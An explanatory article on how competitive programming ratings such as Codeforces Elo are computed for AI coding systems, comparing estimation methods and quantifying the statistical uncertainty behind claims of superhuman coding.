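# What top competitive programming ratings can show about superhuman coding

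## Contests, ratings and three meanings of superhuman

Competitive programming is a sport in which people solve algorithmic puzzles by writing short programs against the clock. The larger contest sites use each person's past placings to calculate a rating, much as chess federations do for chess players. Since 2022, AI developers have published ratings for their own systems on the same scale as humans, usually that of Codeforces, a site with well over a million registered accounts. The early ratings were in the lower half of the range, while the newest exceed those of all but a handful of people. Whether such a rating proves that AI systems now write code better than any human can, as readers often assume, depends on how it was obtained and on who the strongest human opponents were.

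### How a contest works

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual contest format. Contestants have about three hours to solve between five and ten problems. Each problem consists of a written task, a format for input and output, and a few worked examples. A contestant sends a program to the organiser's server, which runs it on many hidden tests with time and memory limits and reports whether it passed. Contestants who solve more problems place higher, harder problems often carry more points, and slow or failed submissions are penalised.

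For example, Li and colleagues reproduce a problem of medium difficulty in which the program receives two strings, s and t, each up to 100,000 letters long. It must decide whether someone typing s could end up with t if they may press backspace in place of any of the letters, where each press deletes the last remaining letter. Trying every choice of backspaces would take far too long, because a string of that length allows 2^100,000 of them and the program has two seconds. The trick is to read both strings from the end. If the last letters match, the program keeps them and moves one step back in each string. If they differ, the typist must have pressed backspace instead of the last letter of s, which also removes the letter before it, so the program skips two letters of s. The answer is yes if the program matches all of t and no if s runs out first. The code takes about 25 lines, and most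 of the difficulty lies in seeing the trick.

Codeforces holds a round of about two hours roughly once a week. Its divisions are based on rating, with Division 1 for people at 1,900 and above, Division 2 for those below 2,100, Division 3 for those below 1,600 and Division 4 for those below 1,400. Titles also depend on rating, from Newbie (below 1,200) through Expert (1,600), Master (2,100) and Grandmaster (2,400) to Legendary Grandmaster (3,000). Users who reach 4,000 get their own handle as their title, as Gennady Korotkevich ("tourist") and Lingyu Jiang ("jiangly") have.

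AtCoder is a Japanese contest site with its own rating scale. Its annual World Tour Finals in Tokyo have an algorithm division, for puzzles with exact answers, and a heuristic division, where contestants try to score as high as possible on one open-ended task (Understanding AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026).

At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a yearly contest for school pupils, entrants had ten hours to solve six problems. They could submit up to 50 times per problem and earned partial credit for solving easier versions.

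### What a rating predicts

The arithmetic comes from chess. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised a system that the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960, and Codeforces uses a relative of it for contests with thousands of entrants. If competitor A has rating Ra and competitor B has rating Rb, the estimated probability that A finishes ahead of B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

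| A's lead in points | Probability that A finishes ahead | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | even |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |

Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to everybody's rating would not change any forecast. A rating therefore has meaning only inside its rating pool, the set of people whose results against one another define the scale. A 2,400 on Codeforces can't be compared with a 2,400 on AtCoder or in chess.

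### Averages and their uncertainty

Competitors do better in some contests than in others. To measure this variation, one can compute a performance rating for each contest, which is the rating at which a competitor's expected place equals their actual place. For example, someone whose performance ratings in five contests are 2,200, 2,200, 2,400, 2,600 and 2,600 has an average of 2,400.

The standard deviation measures how far results typically lie from that average. To calculate it, one squares each distance from the average, adds up the squares, divides by one less than the number of results and takes the square root. Here the squares add up to 160,000, dividing by four gives 40,000, and the square root of that is 200 points. The per-contest spread is the standard deviation of a competitor's results from contest to contest.

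The standard error is the uncertainty of the average itself. It is smaller than the spread, because good and bad days partly cancel out. For independent contests it equals the spread divided by the square root of their number: 200 divided by √5, or about 89 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the average, in this case from roughly 2,220 to 2,580. If the competitor repeated the whole exercise 100 times, five contests each time, about 95 of the intervals would cover their true level. (With only five results the spread is itself a rough guess. A careful statistician would use 2.8 standard errors here, which widens the interval to about 2,150 to 2,650.)

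That interval is wide. By Elo's formula, someone rated 2,580 finishes ahead of someone rated 2,220 about 89% of the time, and five contests of this kind would not be enough to determine which of the two ratings the competitor had. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of contests, so halving it takes four times as many.

### Ratings reported for AI systems

No AI system listed below is known to have earned its rating the way an ordinary Codeforces user does. The developers who have described their methods gave their systems problems from past contests and estimated ratings from the results.

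- 2022: 1,238 for AlphaCode, a DeepMind system, which Li and colleagues estimated from ten simulated contests.
- September 2024: 808 for GPT-4o, 1,258 for o1-preview and 1,673 for o1, the last two being OpenAI's first "reasoning" models, trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI published the figures in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024).
- December 2024: about 2,727 for o3, the successor to o1. OpenAI's researchers revised this slightly, to 2,724, in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025).
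- August 2025: 2,719 for o4-mini and 2,706 for o3, both with access to tools, in a chart that OpenAI published with its open-weight gpt-oss models.
- February 2026: 3,455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a slower and more thorough mode of Google's Gemini model, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*.
- April 2026: 3,206 for DeepSeek V4, which DeepSeek equated with 23rd place among active human programmers, as ForkLog reported.
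- Later in 2026: 3,471 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the highest figure in AnotherWrapper's *Codeforces leaderboard* (2026), a third-party listing.

The developers calculated these numbers themselves. When the o3 figure appeared, a Codeforces user, di_z, objected that nobody outside OpenAI knew which problems the model had solved or whether they were new, and proposed that OpenAI enter its models in live rounds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that Google's figure is based on a single attempt at each of 222 problems from contests between April and October 2025. Google included only problems with a difficulty rating above 1,500, the rating of a problem that a contestant rated 1,500 has an even chance of solving.

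A rating also applies to the whole set-up, not just the model. A version of o1 that OpenAI tuned for the 2024 informatics olympiad was rated 1,807 on its own. A simple filter that threw out programs failing the public example tests raised the rating to 2,092. The full selection procedure, which generated many candidate programs, grouped them by behaviour and ranked them, raised it to 2,214. This added about 400 points, a gap that corresponds to odds of ten to one, without any change to the trained model. In OpenAI's chart, the larger gpt-oss model is also rated higher with tools (2,622) than without (2,463).

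Percentiles need the same caution, because they depend on who is in the comparison group. AlphaCode finished on average in the top 54.3% of each contest, beating a little under half of the entrants, but its rating was higher than those of 72% of users who had entered at least one contest in the previous six months. Li and colleagues suspect that stronger competitors enter more regularly, which would make the field in any given contest stronger than that wider group. Two years later, OpenAI gave o1-preview a rating of 1,258, slightly higher than AlphaCode's, but reported only the 62nd percentile. The two teams may have defined their comparison groups differently, or the pool may have changed, but the published figures are not enough to tell. Everyone in these groups also chose to take up competitive programming, so even the 50th percentile does not represent the average programmer.

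Small differences near the top of the list carry little information. DeepSeek's 3,471 and Google's 3,455 are 16 points apart, which gives DeepSeek a 52% chance of finishing ahead under Elo's formula, if the two companies measured the same thing in the same way. The comparison figures published with DeepSeek V4 put GPT-5.4 at 3,168 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 3,052, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*. V4's lead over GPT-5.4 is 38 points, or about a 55% chance of finishing ahead.

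### Three claims

People use "superhuman" for several claims that need very different amounts of evidence.

*Elite level* means that a system outperforms nearly all rated humans. This is the easiest claim to support. Most rated humans are hundreds of points below the top, so the claim holds even if the system's rating is off by 150 points in either direction.

*Level with the best* means that the evidence does not show a difference between the system and the strongest humans. Having less evidence makes this claim easier to satisfy. After only two contests, the interval around a system's rating is so wide that it may overlap with the ratings of both the world's best competitor and people far down the list. The claim is informative only if the system has entered enough contests that a real gap would have shown up.

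*Superhuman in contests* means that the system finishes above the best human more often than not, and that the 95% interval for its chance of doing so excludes 50%. If the estimated chance is 60% and the interval runs from 45% to 75%, the claim fails, because a system no better than its opponent could have produced the same results. With an interval from 52% to 68%, the claim would hold. It covers only contests, where problems are short and self-contained and a server can judge an answer in seconds. Much professional programming is not like that, and OpenAI's researchers used separate tests for it, including a set of 500 real software issues, alongside o3's contest results.

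The o3 result of early 2025 shows how far elite performance in contests can be from superhuman performance. A rating of 2,724 put o3 at the 99.8th percentile, and its developers estimated that it would rank among the top 200 active participants worldwide. That is elite, but they also wrote that "the very best human competitors remain much stronger than o3". By a count of their results table, o3 solved 73 of 102 problems across 12 contests, or about 72%, while the strongest humans solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered.

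A copy of the Codeforces leaderboard from early 2025, shown beside the user thread *So it's official O3 mini reached +2k and O3 2700 ELO ratings*, lists Korotkevich first at 3,856 and the tenth-placed competitor at 3,431. Elo's formula gives o3 a chance of about 1 in 60 of finishing ahead of the tenth-placed competitor and about 1 in 680 of finishing ahead of Korotkevich. Although o3 had already passed 99.8% of the field, it was 1,132 points below Korotkevich, a larger gap than the one between o1 and o3. Percentiles compress the top of the scale, where a few hundred people are spread over more than a thousand points.

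Developers have since closed most of that distance. Google's rating of 3,455 would have taken ninth place on the same leaderboard. The strongest evidence from 2026 is a live contest result, which did not come with a rating. An OpenAI system won the algorithm division of that year's AtCoder World Tour Finals with 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

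## How ratings are computed for people and for AI systems

After every contest, Codeforces updates a person's rating by comparing the place they took with the place expected from their previous rating. AI developers instead estimate a rating, either from the place a system would have taken in past contests or from the difficulty of the problems it solved. For the same set of solutions, the two estimates can differ by hundreds of points.

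### The update for people

Suppose that five people enter a contest with four problems, whose difficulty ratings are 1,200, 1,600, 2,000 and 2,400. It ends like this:

| Place | Contestant | Rating before | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 2,400 | 4 |
| 2 | Chloe | 2,000 | 3 |
| 3 | Ben | 2,200 | 3, more slowly than Chloe |
| 4 | Dev | 1,800 | 2 |
| 5 | Ella | 1,600 | 1 |

Chloe did better than her rating predicted, so her rating should rise. The size of the increase depends on formulas that Codeforces's founder, Mike Mirzayanov, made public. *Open Codeforces Rating System* (MikeMirzayanov, 2015) describes them as Elo's system extended to contests with many participants.

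The calculation starts with Chloe's expected place, which Codeforces calls her seed:

seed = 1 + the sum, over every other entrant j, of 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rj)/400))

Here r is Chloe's old rating and rj is the old rating of entrant j. Each term in the sum is Elo's estimate of the chance that j finishes ahead of her. The chances are 0.91 for Ana, 0.76 for Ben, 0.24 for Dev and 0.09 for Ella, which add up to 2. The formula adds 1 because someone whom nobody beats finishes in place 1, so Chloe's expected place is third.

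Sorting the entrants by rating would also have put Chloe third, but the two methods often give different results. In the comments under the post in which MikeMirzayanov introduced ratings, around 2010, one user gave the example of a top entrant rated 3,000. This entrant's expected place is very close to first if everyone else has 1,000, but near the middle of the field if everyone else has 2,999. Another user pointed out that under simple sorting the top-rated entrant could never gain rating, since nobody can finish above first. With Elo's sum, the favourite's expected place is always worse than first, so a win counts as better than expected.

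Codeforces next determines each entrant's actual place from problem scores and penalties, which have no further effect on ratings. Chloe took second place, and her rating would change by the same amount whether she had missed first place by one point or by a thousand.

Her performance rating for the day is the rating that would have made her expected place second against the same four opponents. Raising r lowers every term in the sum, so a computer can find this rating by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. It is about 2,323.

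Codeforces does not move Chloe to 2,323, or even halfway there. It first takes the mean of her expected and actual places, which is 2.5, and finds the rating R at which 2.5 would be her expected place. That is about 2,162. Then it moves her half of the distance from her old rating to R:

new rating = r + (R − r)/2 = 2,000 + 162/2 = 2,081

Chloe gains 81 points, a quarter of the 323-point gap between her rating and her performance. This agrees with *Thoughts on Codeforces Rating System* (rng_58, 2017), an analysis by a Codeforces user. Half of R comes from the latest contest and half from the old rating, and the new rating is halfway between the old one and R, so about 25% of it comes from the latest contest and 75% from everything before. This example uses the ordinary mean of the two places, but the Codeforces formulas use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which would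 give Chloe 2,089. Codeforces then applies small corrections to everybody's rating to limit inflation.

Each new contest receives a quarter of the weight, so old results fade quickly. After eight more contests, the original rating makes up only about 10% of the current one. This kind of rating is a running average that depends heavily on an active competitor's last few months of results.

rng_58 thought a quarter was too much for someone with a hundred contests behind them, since people rarely become much weaker overnight and a terrible result is more likely to be bad luck. The revised post proposed replacing the factor of one half in the update with a factor that depends on experience. It would be 1 in a person's first contest, 0.56 in the second, and would approach 0.2 after many. For a veteran, the latest contest would then make up about 10% of the new rating.

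### Systems that store an uncertainty

The proposal tries to fix a gap in the Codeforces system, which stores one number per person and so updates a 2,000 rating the same way whether it was earned over two contests or two hundred. Bayesian rating systems store both an estimate of skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. In Glicko, an extension of Elo's system common in chess and Go, uncertainty about a newcomer's skill starts high and shrinks as results come in, and rating changes shrink with it.

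Glicko rates players using two-player games. TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for the video game *Halo*, handles larger groups. It assumes that each player has one hidden level of performance per match and that the final ranking shows the order of those levels. *Yet Another Rating System for CodeForces* (nikgaevoy, 2020) applies an improved version of TrueSkill to past Codeforces rounds.

Ebtekar and Liu (2021), in *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions*, built a simpler system, Elo-MMR, on nearly the same assumptions. They distinguish a person's skill, which drifts slowly, from their performance, which varies around that skill from contest to contest. Neither can be observed directly, but with thousands of entrants, the standings determine each performance so precisely that the system can treat it as known. This splits the calculation into two phases.

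In the first phase, the system finds the performance p at which a person's expected place equals their actual place. Codeforces does the same, but this system gives each opponent j a weight of 1/δj, where δj² = σj² + β². Here σj is the uncertainty about that opponent's skill, and β is how much performances normally vary around skill. Beating someone with a well-established rating therefore counts for more than beating a newcomer whose rating could be far off.

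The second phase combines p with the old estimate. In the simplest version, where every distribution is a bell curve, the formulas are

new rating = μ + K(p − μ), with K = σ² / (σ² + β²)

new uncertainty = √(σ²β² / (σ² + β²))

where μ is the old rating and σ the old uncertainty. Take Chloe's old rating of 2,000 and her performance of 2,323, and let β be 200 points. If she is a veteran with an uncertainty of 100 points, K is 0.2. Her rating goes to about 2,065 and her uncertainty falls to 89. If she is a newcomer with an uncertainty of 350, K is 0.75, and the same result moves her to about 2,244 with an uncertainty of 174. Codeforces would give both versions of Chloe the same 25%.

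Between contests, Elo-MMR slightly increases the uncertainty in every active player's rating, because people train or get rusty. Otherwise the uncertainty would eventually become so small that new results barely changed a veteran's rating. Ebtekar and Liu's preferred version also replaces the bell curve for performances with a logistic curve, which has thicker tails. The rating then behaves like an average when results are ordinary and more like a median when one of them is extreme, so one very bad result can't lower it much.

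Glicko-2 and the rating system of TopCoder, an older contest site, track how erratic each player's results are and enlarge the rating changes of erratic players. Some players found that they could lose on purpose to be rated as erratic, then win back more points than they had lost. Ebtekar and Liu prove that no version of Elo-MMR rewards this. In their tests on more than 300,000 Codeforces users and about 1,000 contests, Elo-MMR also predicted results better than Codeforces's own system.

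These rating systems are useful for interpreting an AI system's rating mainly because they also give a margin of error. Codeforces doesn't publish one, and neither do most AI developers.

### Inserting an AI system into old standings

The most direct way to rate an AI system is to give it the problems of a past contest, work out its score, and see where it would have finished. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CODEELO*, a benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team, turned this into a standard procedure. For each contest they solve

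m = the sum, over i = 1 to n, of 1 / (1 + 10^((r − ri)/400))

where n is the number of humans in the contest, ri is the rating of human i, m is the place that the AI system takes among them and r is the unknown, the system's performance rating in that contest. They repeat this for every contest and average the results.

The equation resembles the one for Chloe's expected place, but the 1 at the front is missing. This is probably a mistake, because m runs from 1 to n + 1 and the sum can never exceed n, so an AI system that finished last could not get a rating. The omission moves the system by one place, which changes little in a contest with thousands of entrants but matters a great deal near the top of the standings or in a tiny field.

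For example, suppose an AI system joins the contest above. It solves the three easier problems and fails the hardest, as Chloe and Ben did, but submits its solutions sooner, so it takes second place out of six. With the 1 included, the five humans' chances of finishing ahead of it must add up to 1, which happens at a rating of about 2,361. At that rating, the chances are 0.56 for Ana, 0.28 for Ben, 0.11 for Chloe, 0.04 for Dev and 0.01 for Ella. Without the 1, the chances must add up to 2, which lowers the rating to about 2,112.

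Speed has an equally large effect. If the AI system had submitted the same three solutions after Chloe but before Ben, it would have finished third, with a rating of 2,112. If it had been slower than both, it would have finished fourth, with 1,888. These jumps would be smaller in a real contest, but when many people solve the same number of problems, submission times still spread them over a wide range of places.

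The rules about time and attempts therefore influence the result. Quan and colleagues assume that a model answers within the first minute, because models are so much faster than people, so they subtract nothing for time. They allow up to eight attempts per problem and apply the usual penalty for each failure before a success. A program submits the code to Codeforces, which gives access to the site's hidden tests and to its checkers for problems with many valid answers. Such problems made up 30 of 100 in a sample they examined.

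CodeElo rated 33 models on 387 problems from 54 contests held between May and November 2024. It left out Division 1, the contests for the strongest entrants, because most of the models tested could not solve even the easiest problems there. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rating, 1,578, and only one other model passed 1,000. These models are weak by 2026 standards, but the rating procedure is still in use.

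In the same study, o1-mini's rating was 1,906 in Division 3 contests but only 1,197 in contests that combined Divisions 1 and 2. Those ratings would be close together if the method measured a fixed skill. Because they differ so much, the average depends on the mix of contests, and 33 of the 54 came from Division 2.

Quan and colleagues argue that their average estimates the same quantity as an official rating, with much less random variation. They describe Codeforces as moving a rating halfway towards the latest performance, which is twice the weight that rng_58 found. They conclude that an account's rating varies as much as a single contest result, but their own formula implies that it varies less. If V is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of one result, a rating that moves halfway each time settles at a variance of V/3, and one that moves a quarter of the way settles at V/7.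 An average over 54 independent contests has a variance of V/54, so it still varies less than an official rating, though by a smaller factor than they claim.

*Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same insertion method with stricter time rules. The system has four cooperating agents built around a language model: one plans a solution, one writes it, one builds tests and one tries to break the program. It worked through each contest in a single session within the official time limit, and a problem counted only if the Codeforces judge accepted the solution before the contest closed. The evaluation covered 76 problems from 12 Division 2 and combined-division rounds.

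The system reached an estimated rating above 3,000 using GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6. Without the agents, the same models reached between 2,700 and 2,850. The paper describes the rounds, numbered 952 to 963, as later than the models' training data, but Codeforces held rounds with those numbers in the summer of 2024, long before any of the three models came out. The models may have seen the problems and their solutions in training, which would raise all of these estimates.

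### Treating each problem as an opponent

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, ignore the standings. They treat each problem as an opponent whose rating is its difficulty rating, so that solving it counts as a win and failing counts as a loss. A system with rating r solves problem i with probability

πi(r) = 1 / (1 + 10^((di − r)/400))

where di is the difficulty rating of the problem. When r equals di, the probability is one half, which matches the definition of a difficulty rating.

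The method then looks for the r that best explains the results. It also assumes a prior, a guess about r before any results come in, in the form of a bell curve with mean μ0 and standard deviation σ0. The most probable rating is the one that maximises

L(r) = the sum, over all problems i, of [yi ln πi(r) + (1 − yi) ln(1 − πi(r))] − (r − μ0)² / (2σ0²)

Here yi is 1 if the system solved problem i and 0 if it failed, and ln is the natural logarithm. The sum favours values of r that make the observed results more likely, and the last term penalises values far from the prior mean.

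Setting the slope of L to zero gives a condition that is easier to read:

problems solved − problems expected = 174 × (r − μ0) / σ0²

The number 174 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. Without a prior, the right-hand side is zero, and the best r is the rating at which the system would be expected to solve as many problems as it did.

In the example, the AI system solved three of the four problems. At a rating of 2,215, its chances of solving each problem are 0.997, 0.97, 0.78 and 0.26, which add up to 3, so 2,215 is the estimate without a prior. With a prior that has a mean of 1,500 and a standard deviation of 500, the estimate drops to about 2,052. At that rating, the expected number of solved problems is 2.62, and the prior accounts for the remaining 0.38.

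The prior has this much influence only because there are so few problems. If the system got the same result in twenty such contests, the prior would lower the estimate by only about 11 points. The method also produces a standard deviation from how sharply L curves at its peak, because a flat peak means that many ratings explain the results almost equally well. For the single contest with the prior, the standard deviation is about 236 points.

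Because ratings account for difficulty, a model can have a higher rating on a topic where it solves a smaller share of the problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, in its high-effort setting, solved 75% of the problems that use a technique called two pointers, but only 37% of those that need a data structure called a segment tree. The two-pointer problems had a mean difficulty of 1,777 and the segment-tree problems 2,629. Zheng and colleagues calculated ratings of 1,923 for two pointers and 2,495 for segment trees, so the model was much stronger on segment trees.

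LiveCodeBench Pro had 584 problems by April 2025, from Codeforces, university contests and informatics olympiads. The problems were collected as contests took place, before solutions were online. The ratings are based on the Codeforces problems. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, so it could not run its code before submitting. o4-mini with high effort was rated 2,116. OpenAI had published a rating of 2,719 for o4-mini with tools and several attempts.

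Part of that gap comes from the extra attempts. With medium effort, the model's rating rose from 1,793 with one attempt to 2,334 with ten. That was still about 400 points below OpenAI's figure, a difference Zheng and colleagues attribute mainly to tools. With a terminal, a model can catch compilation errors, test the examples, and compare a fast program with a slow but reliable one on thousands of small inputs. This explanation is a conjecture, because they did not rerun the benchmark with tools, and the two evaluations also differed in their problems and in the model's effort setting.

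### Why the answers differ

For one contest and one set of three solutions, the methods give the following ratings:

| Method | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Standings insertion, second place | 2,361 |
| Standings insertion, second place, without the leading 1 | 2,112 |
| Problem difficulty, no prior | 2,215 |
| Problem difficulty, prior of 1,500 ± 500 | 2,052 |

Standings insertion gives the AI system credit for finishing ahead of Ben and Chloe, who solved the same problems more slowly. The problem-difficulty method ignores submission times. Zheng and colleagues estimate that evaluations which assume instant typing give a model an unearned 200 to 300 points. Their method is less neutral with respect to speed than they present it to be, because difficulty ratings come from people working against the clock. A problem late in a round can get a high rating partly because few people had time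 to reach it, and a model that takes each problem separately does not face that pressure.

The methods also compare the system with different people. Insertion uses only the humans who entered that contest, so its result depends partly on their luck that day. If Ana had missed the contest, the AI system would have finished first, and the equation with the leading 1 would have had no finite solution. Difficulty ratings also come from human results in one contest, but the calculation treats them as fixed, so Ana's absence would have changed the estimate only if it had changed those ratings.

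Under both methods, a model's rating depends on the type of contest, so no single rating describes its strength on every kind of problem. By the problem-difficulty method, o3-mini was rated 1,923 on Division 3 problems and 1,492 on those from the combined divisions. The insertion method showed a drop in the same direction for o1-mini. Zheng and colleagues suggest that problems in the easier divisions reward standard techniques, which models have learned well, while harder rounds depend more on original observations.

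An official account rating would be a third quantity, which depends on the order of the contests and the account's starting rating. For example, if an account began at 1,400 and performed at 2,361 in every round, the 25% rule would leave it at about 2,265 after eight rounds, almost 100 points below the average from the insertion method. Codeforces also leaves a rating unchanged when someone registers for a contest but submits nothing, so people can look at the problems and decide not to take part. The AI evaluations, however, count every contest on their list.

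Li, Tian and colleagues state that Solvita's figure is an estimate, not an official Codeforces rating. Quan and colleagues designed their benchmark for past contests only, because Codeforces restricts the use of AI in live ones.

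## How uncertain a rating from a few contests is

Calculating the standard error of a rating requires the per-contest spread, which few developers publish for their AI systems. Elo's formula gives a rough estimate of that spread, and two research papers list their models' ratings for each contest, which allows a better estimate.

### The spread implied by Elo's formula

Elo's formula contains an assumption about how much chance there is in a contest. Suppose that everyone's performance on the day is their rating plus a random amount, and that the higher performance finishes ahead. If A's rating exceeds B's by D points, A finishes ahead unless B's random amount exceeds A's by more than D. The formula gives the probability that A finishes ahead as

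P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D/s)), with s = 400 / ln 10 ≈ 174

This is the cumulative curve of a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly thicker tails than a normal distribution. Its standard deviation is πs/√3, or about 315 points.

The 315 points are the spread of the difference between two people's random amounts. If the two amounts are independent, their variances add, so each person contributes half of 315², and the square root of that is about 223 points. Elo's formula therefore implies a per-contest spread of roughly 220 points for competitors at every rating.

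Ebtekar and Liu used a similar value, 200 points, when they simulated 10,000 players to test their rating system. (They call it a variance, but on this scale it only makes sense as a standard deviation.) Codeforces's method correctly predicted the order of two players 81.7% of the time in the simulated contests and 78.3% of the time in real Codeforces contests. Real contests thus seem a little harder to predict, although the comparison also depends on how widely skill varies within each group of players.

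Ebtekar and Liu also suggest that shorter contests are more variable, and that the variance could be set in inverse proportion to a contest's length. If a two-hour round has a spread of 223 points, a five-hour contest would then have a spread of about 140 points.

The table shows the 95% interval for the implied spread and for a much larger one of 500 points.

| Contests | 95% interval, spread of 223 | 95% interval, spread of 500 |
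|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±199 | ±447 |
| 10 | ±141 | ±316 |
| 50 | ±63 | ±141 |
| 100 | ±45 | ±100 |

A system with a spread of 500 needs five times as many contests as one with a spread of 223 to get the same precision. After ten contests, an average of 3,000 would mean a true level between about 2,860 and 3,140 if the spread is 223, and between about 2,680 and 3,320 if it is 500.

### Spreads measured for AI systems

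Nvidia researchers have published two sets of results from which this uncertainty can be calculated directly. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee et al., 2025) rated two models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), on 51 Codeforces rounds from January to July 2025. Each model made eight independent attempts at every problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct.

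Wang and colleagues estimated the penalty for failed submissions from the share of correct attempts. If k of the eight attempts are correct and their order is random, the expected number of failures before the first success is (8 − k)/(k + 1). A model with one correct attempt out of eight would therefore fail 3.5 times on average and lose 175 points at the usual 50 points per failure. Averaging over the order removes one source of luck, since a real contestant might happen to submit the correct attempt first or last. They then inserted the model into the human standings with the same equation as CodeElo and averaged the 51 results.

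In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used almost the same method for a model with 30 billion parameters, but dropped the 11 rounds for Divisions 3 and 4, leaving 40. The table gives the mean, spread and standard error calculated from the ratings in the two papers, for all of a model's rounds and for the 11 rounds open to the strongest humans (Division 1 or the combined divisions). The largest model's figures are for runs without access to Python.

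| Model | Rounds | Mean rating | Per-contest spread | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 51 | 1,789 | 387 | 54 |
| 14 billion parameters | 51 | 1,932 | 354 | 50 |
| 30 billion parameters | 40 | 2,320 | 411 | 65 |
| 8 billion parameters | 11 open | 1,769 | 560 | 169 |
| 14 billion parameters | 11 open | 2,099 | 498 | 150 |
| 30 billion parameters | 11 open | 2,761 | 578 | 174 |

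Every spread in the table is well above 223. The 14-billion model was rated 2,631 in Round 1015, a Grandmaster rating for a human. In the Division 1 contest of Round 1024, it solved none of the six problems with eight attempts at each, and was rated 938. Even over 51 rounds, its average of 1,932 has a 95% interval of about ±100. Over the open rounds alone, the interval is ±300.

Ratings vary less across all rounds than across the open rounds, mainly because ratings in the lower divisions are capped. In the Division 3 contest of Round 1013, the 8-billion-parameter model came 852nd out of 24,379 and the 14-billion-parameter model came 22nd, but both got a rating of 1,715. The two models' ratings are identical in each of the nine Division 3 rounds, ranging from 1,699 to 1,733. These caps are about 100 points above the highest rating the division is meant for, and the same pattern appears in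 Division 2.

The effect is large for the strongest of the three models. It would have won ten of the Division 2 rounds outright, with ratings from 2,007 to 2,260 for those wins. In Round 1012, which had separate contests for the two divisions, the model was rated 2,007 for placing first among 8,536 entrants in Division 2 and 3,057 for placing 24th among 653 in Division 1.

The model's ratings over the 29 Division 2 rounds have a spread of only about 100 points, because a model at the ceiling gets nearly the same rating every time. Those rounds make the model look steady and also lower its average. Its mean rating in them is 2,152, about 600 points below its mean in the open rounds.

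A rating for last place is close to arbitrary because the insertion equation cannot produce one. The figure of 938 must therefore come from some convention in the calculation, which the appendix does not explain. Without that round, the 14-billion model's spread over the open rounds drops from 498 to 333 points. Even without such outliers, a spread calculated from 11 results is uncertain by about a fifth in either direction. A spread of 500 points is therefore a plausible guess for AI systems of this kind in open contests, and 300 or 600 would not be surprising.

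None of this proves that AI systems are more erratic than people. The 223 points come from a formula, and a proper comparison would use the same method to calculate how much individual humans vary over the same rounds. There is some independent evidence, though, from Zheng and colleagues, who found that humans performed more consistently across types of problem than models did. With high effort, o4-mini had an overall rating of 2,116 but a rating of only around 1,500 on interactive problems, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge.

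A round usually has only five to eight problems, so the result of a model with such uneven abilities depends heavily on which types come up. Wang and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes solved a very hard problem and failed a fairly easy one in the same contest. It did well when a standard technique or a long but routine program was enough, but often failed when a contestant has to try small cases, guess a pattern and build on it. Yang and colleagues report the same weakness in their stronger model.

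If this effect varies independently of ordinary luck, its standard deviation would have to be √(500² − 223²), or about 450 points, to raise the spread from 223 to 500. It would then account for four fifths of the variance.

### Comparing two models on the same rounds

When two AI systems enter the same rounds, part of this variation affects both. The 14-billion model's average is 143 points higher than the 8-billion model's. If the two averages were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(50² + 54²), or about 74 points, and the 95% interval would just include zero.

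A paired comparison instead uses the difference between the two models in each round. The spread of those 51 differences is about 302 points, which gives the average difference a standard error of 42 and an interval from about 58 to 228. The larger model is therefore better on these rounds, although the separate intervals for the two averages did not show this. The two models have the same rating in 26 of the 51 rounds, and in Round 1024 neither solved any Division 1 problem.

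This gain in precision applies only to the comparison between the two models. Both averages could still be too high or too low by the same amount on the human scale, for example if the 51 rounds happened to contain many problems that suit such models.

### The error of an estimate based on problem difficulty

A problem-based rating gets its standard error from the sharpness of the peak in the function L from the previous section. That sharpness is the sum, over all problems, of

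(ln 10 / 400)² × p(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the system solves the problem. Statisticians call this quantity the information in the problem. The standard error is one divided by the square root of the total information. If the method uses a prior with standard deviation σ0, the total also includes 1/σ0².

In the example with four problems, the values of p(1 − p) at the estimated rating of 2,052 are 0.007, 0.064, 0.245 and 0.105. They sum to 0.42, which the formula combines with the prior to give an uncertainty of 236 points. The problem rated 2,000 contributed more than half of the information from the results because its rating was closest to the system's. The easiest problem contributed less than 2%.

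A problem gives the most information about a system's rating when the system has an even chance of solving it. The next table shows how uncertain the rating is after 50 problems of equal difficulty.

| Chance of solving each problem | Standard error with 50 problems | Problems needed for a standard error of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 50 |
| 80% | 61 | 78 |
| 95% | 113 | 263 |
| 99% | 247 | 1,263 |

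When a system solves nearly every problem, a single failure changes its estimated rating a lot. If all 50 problems have the same difficulty, a system that solves 47 rates 478 points above that difficulty, compared with 552 points for 48 solved and 676 for 49. Going from three failures to one therefore adds about 200 points, and two failures out of 50 could easily result from an unclear problem statement or a small coding mistake.

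A rating based on a large benchmark can still be imprecise. Adding hundreds of problems that the system almost always solves raises its average success rate but barely narrows the interval around its rating. Adding problems that it almost never solves also barely narrows the interval. Readers therefore need to know how difficult the problems are as well as how many the rating is based on.

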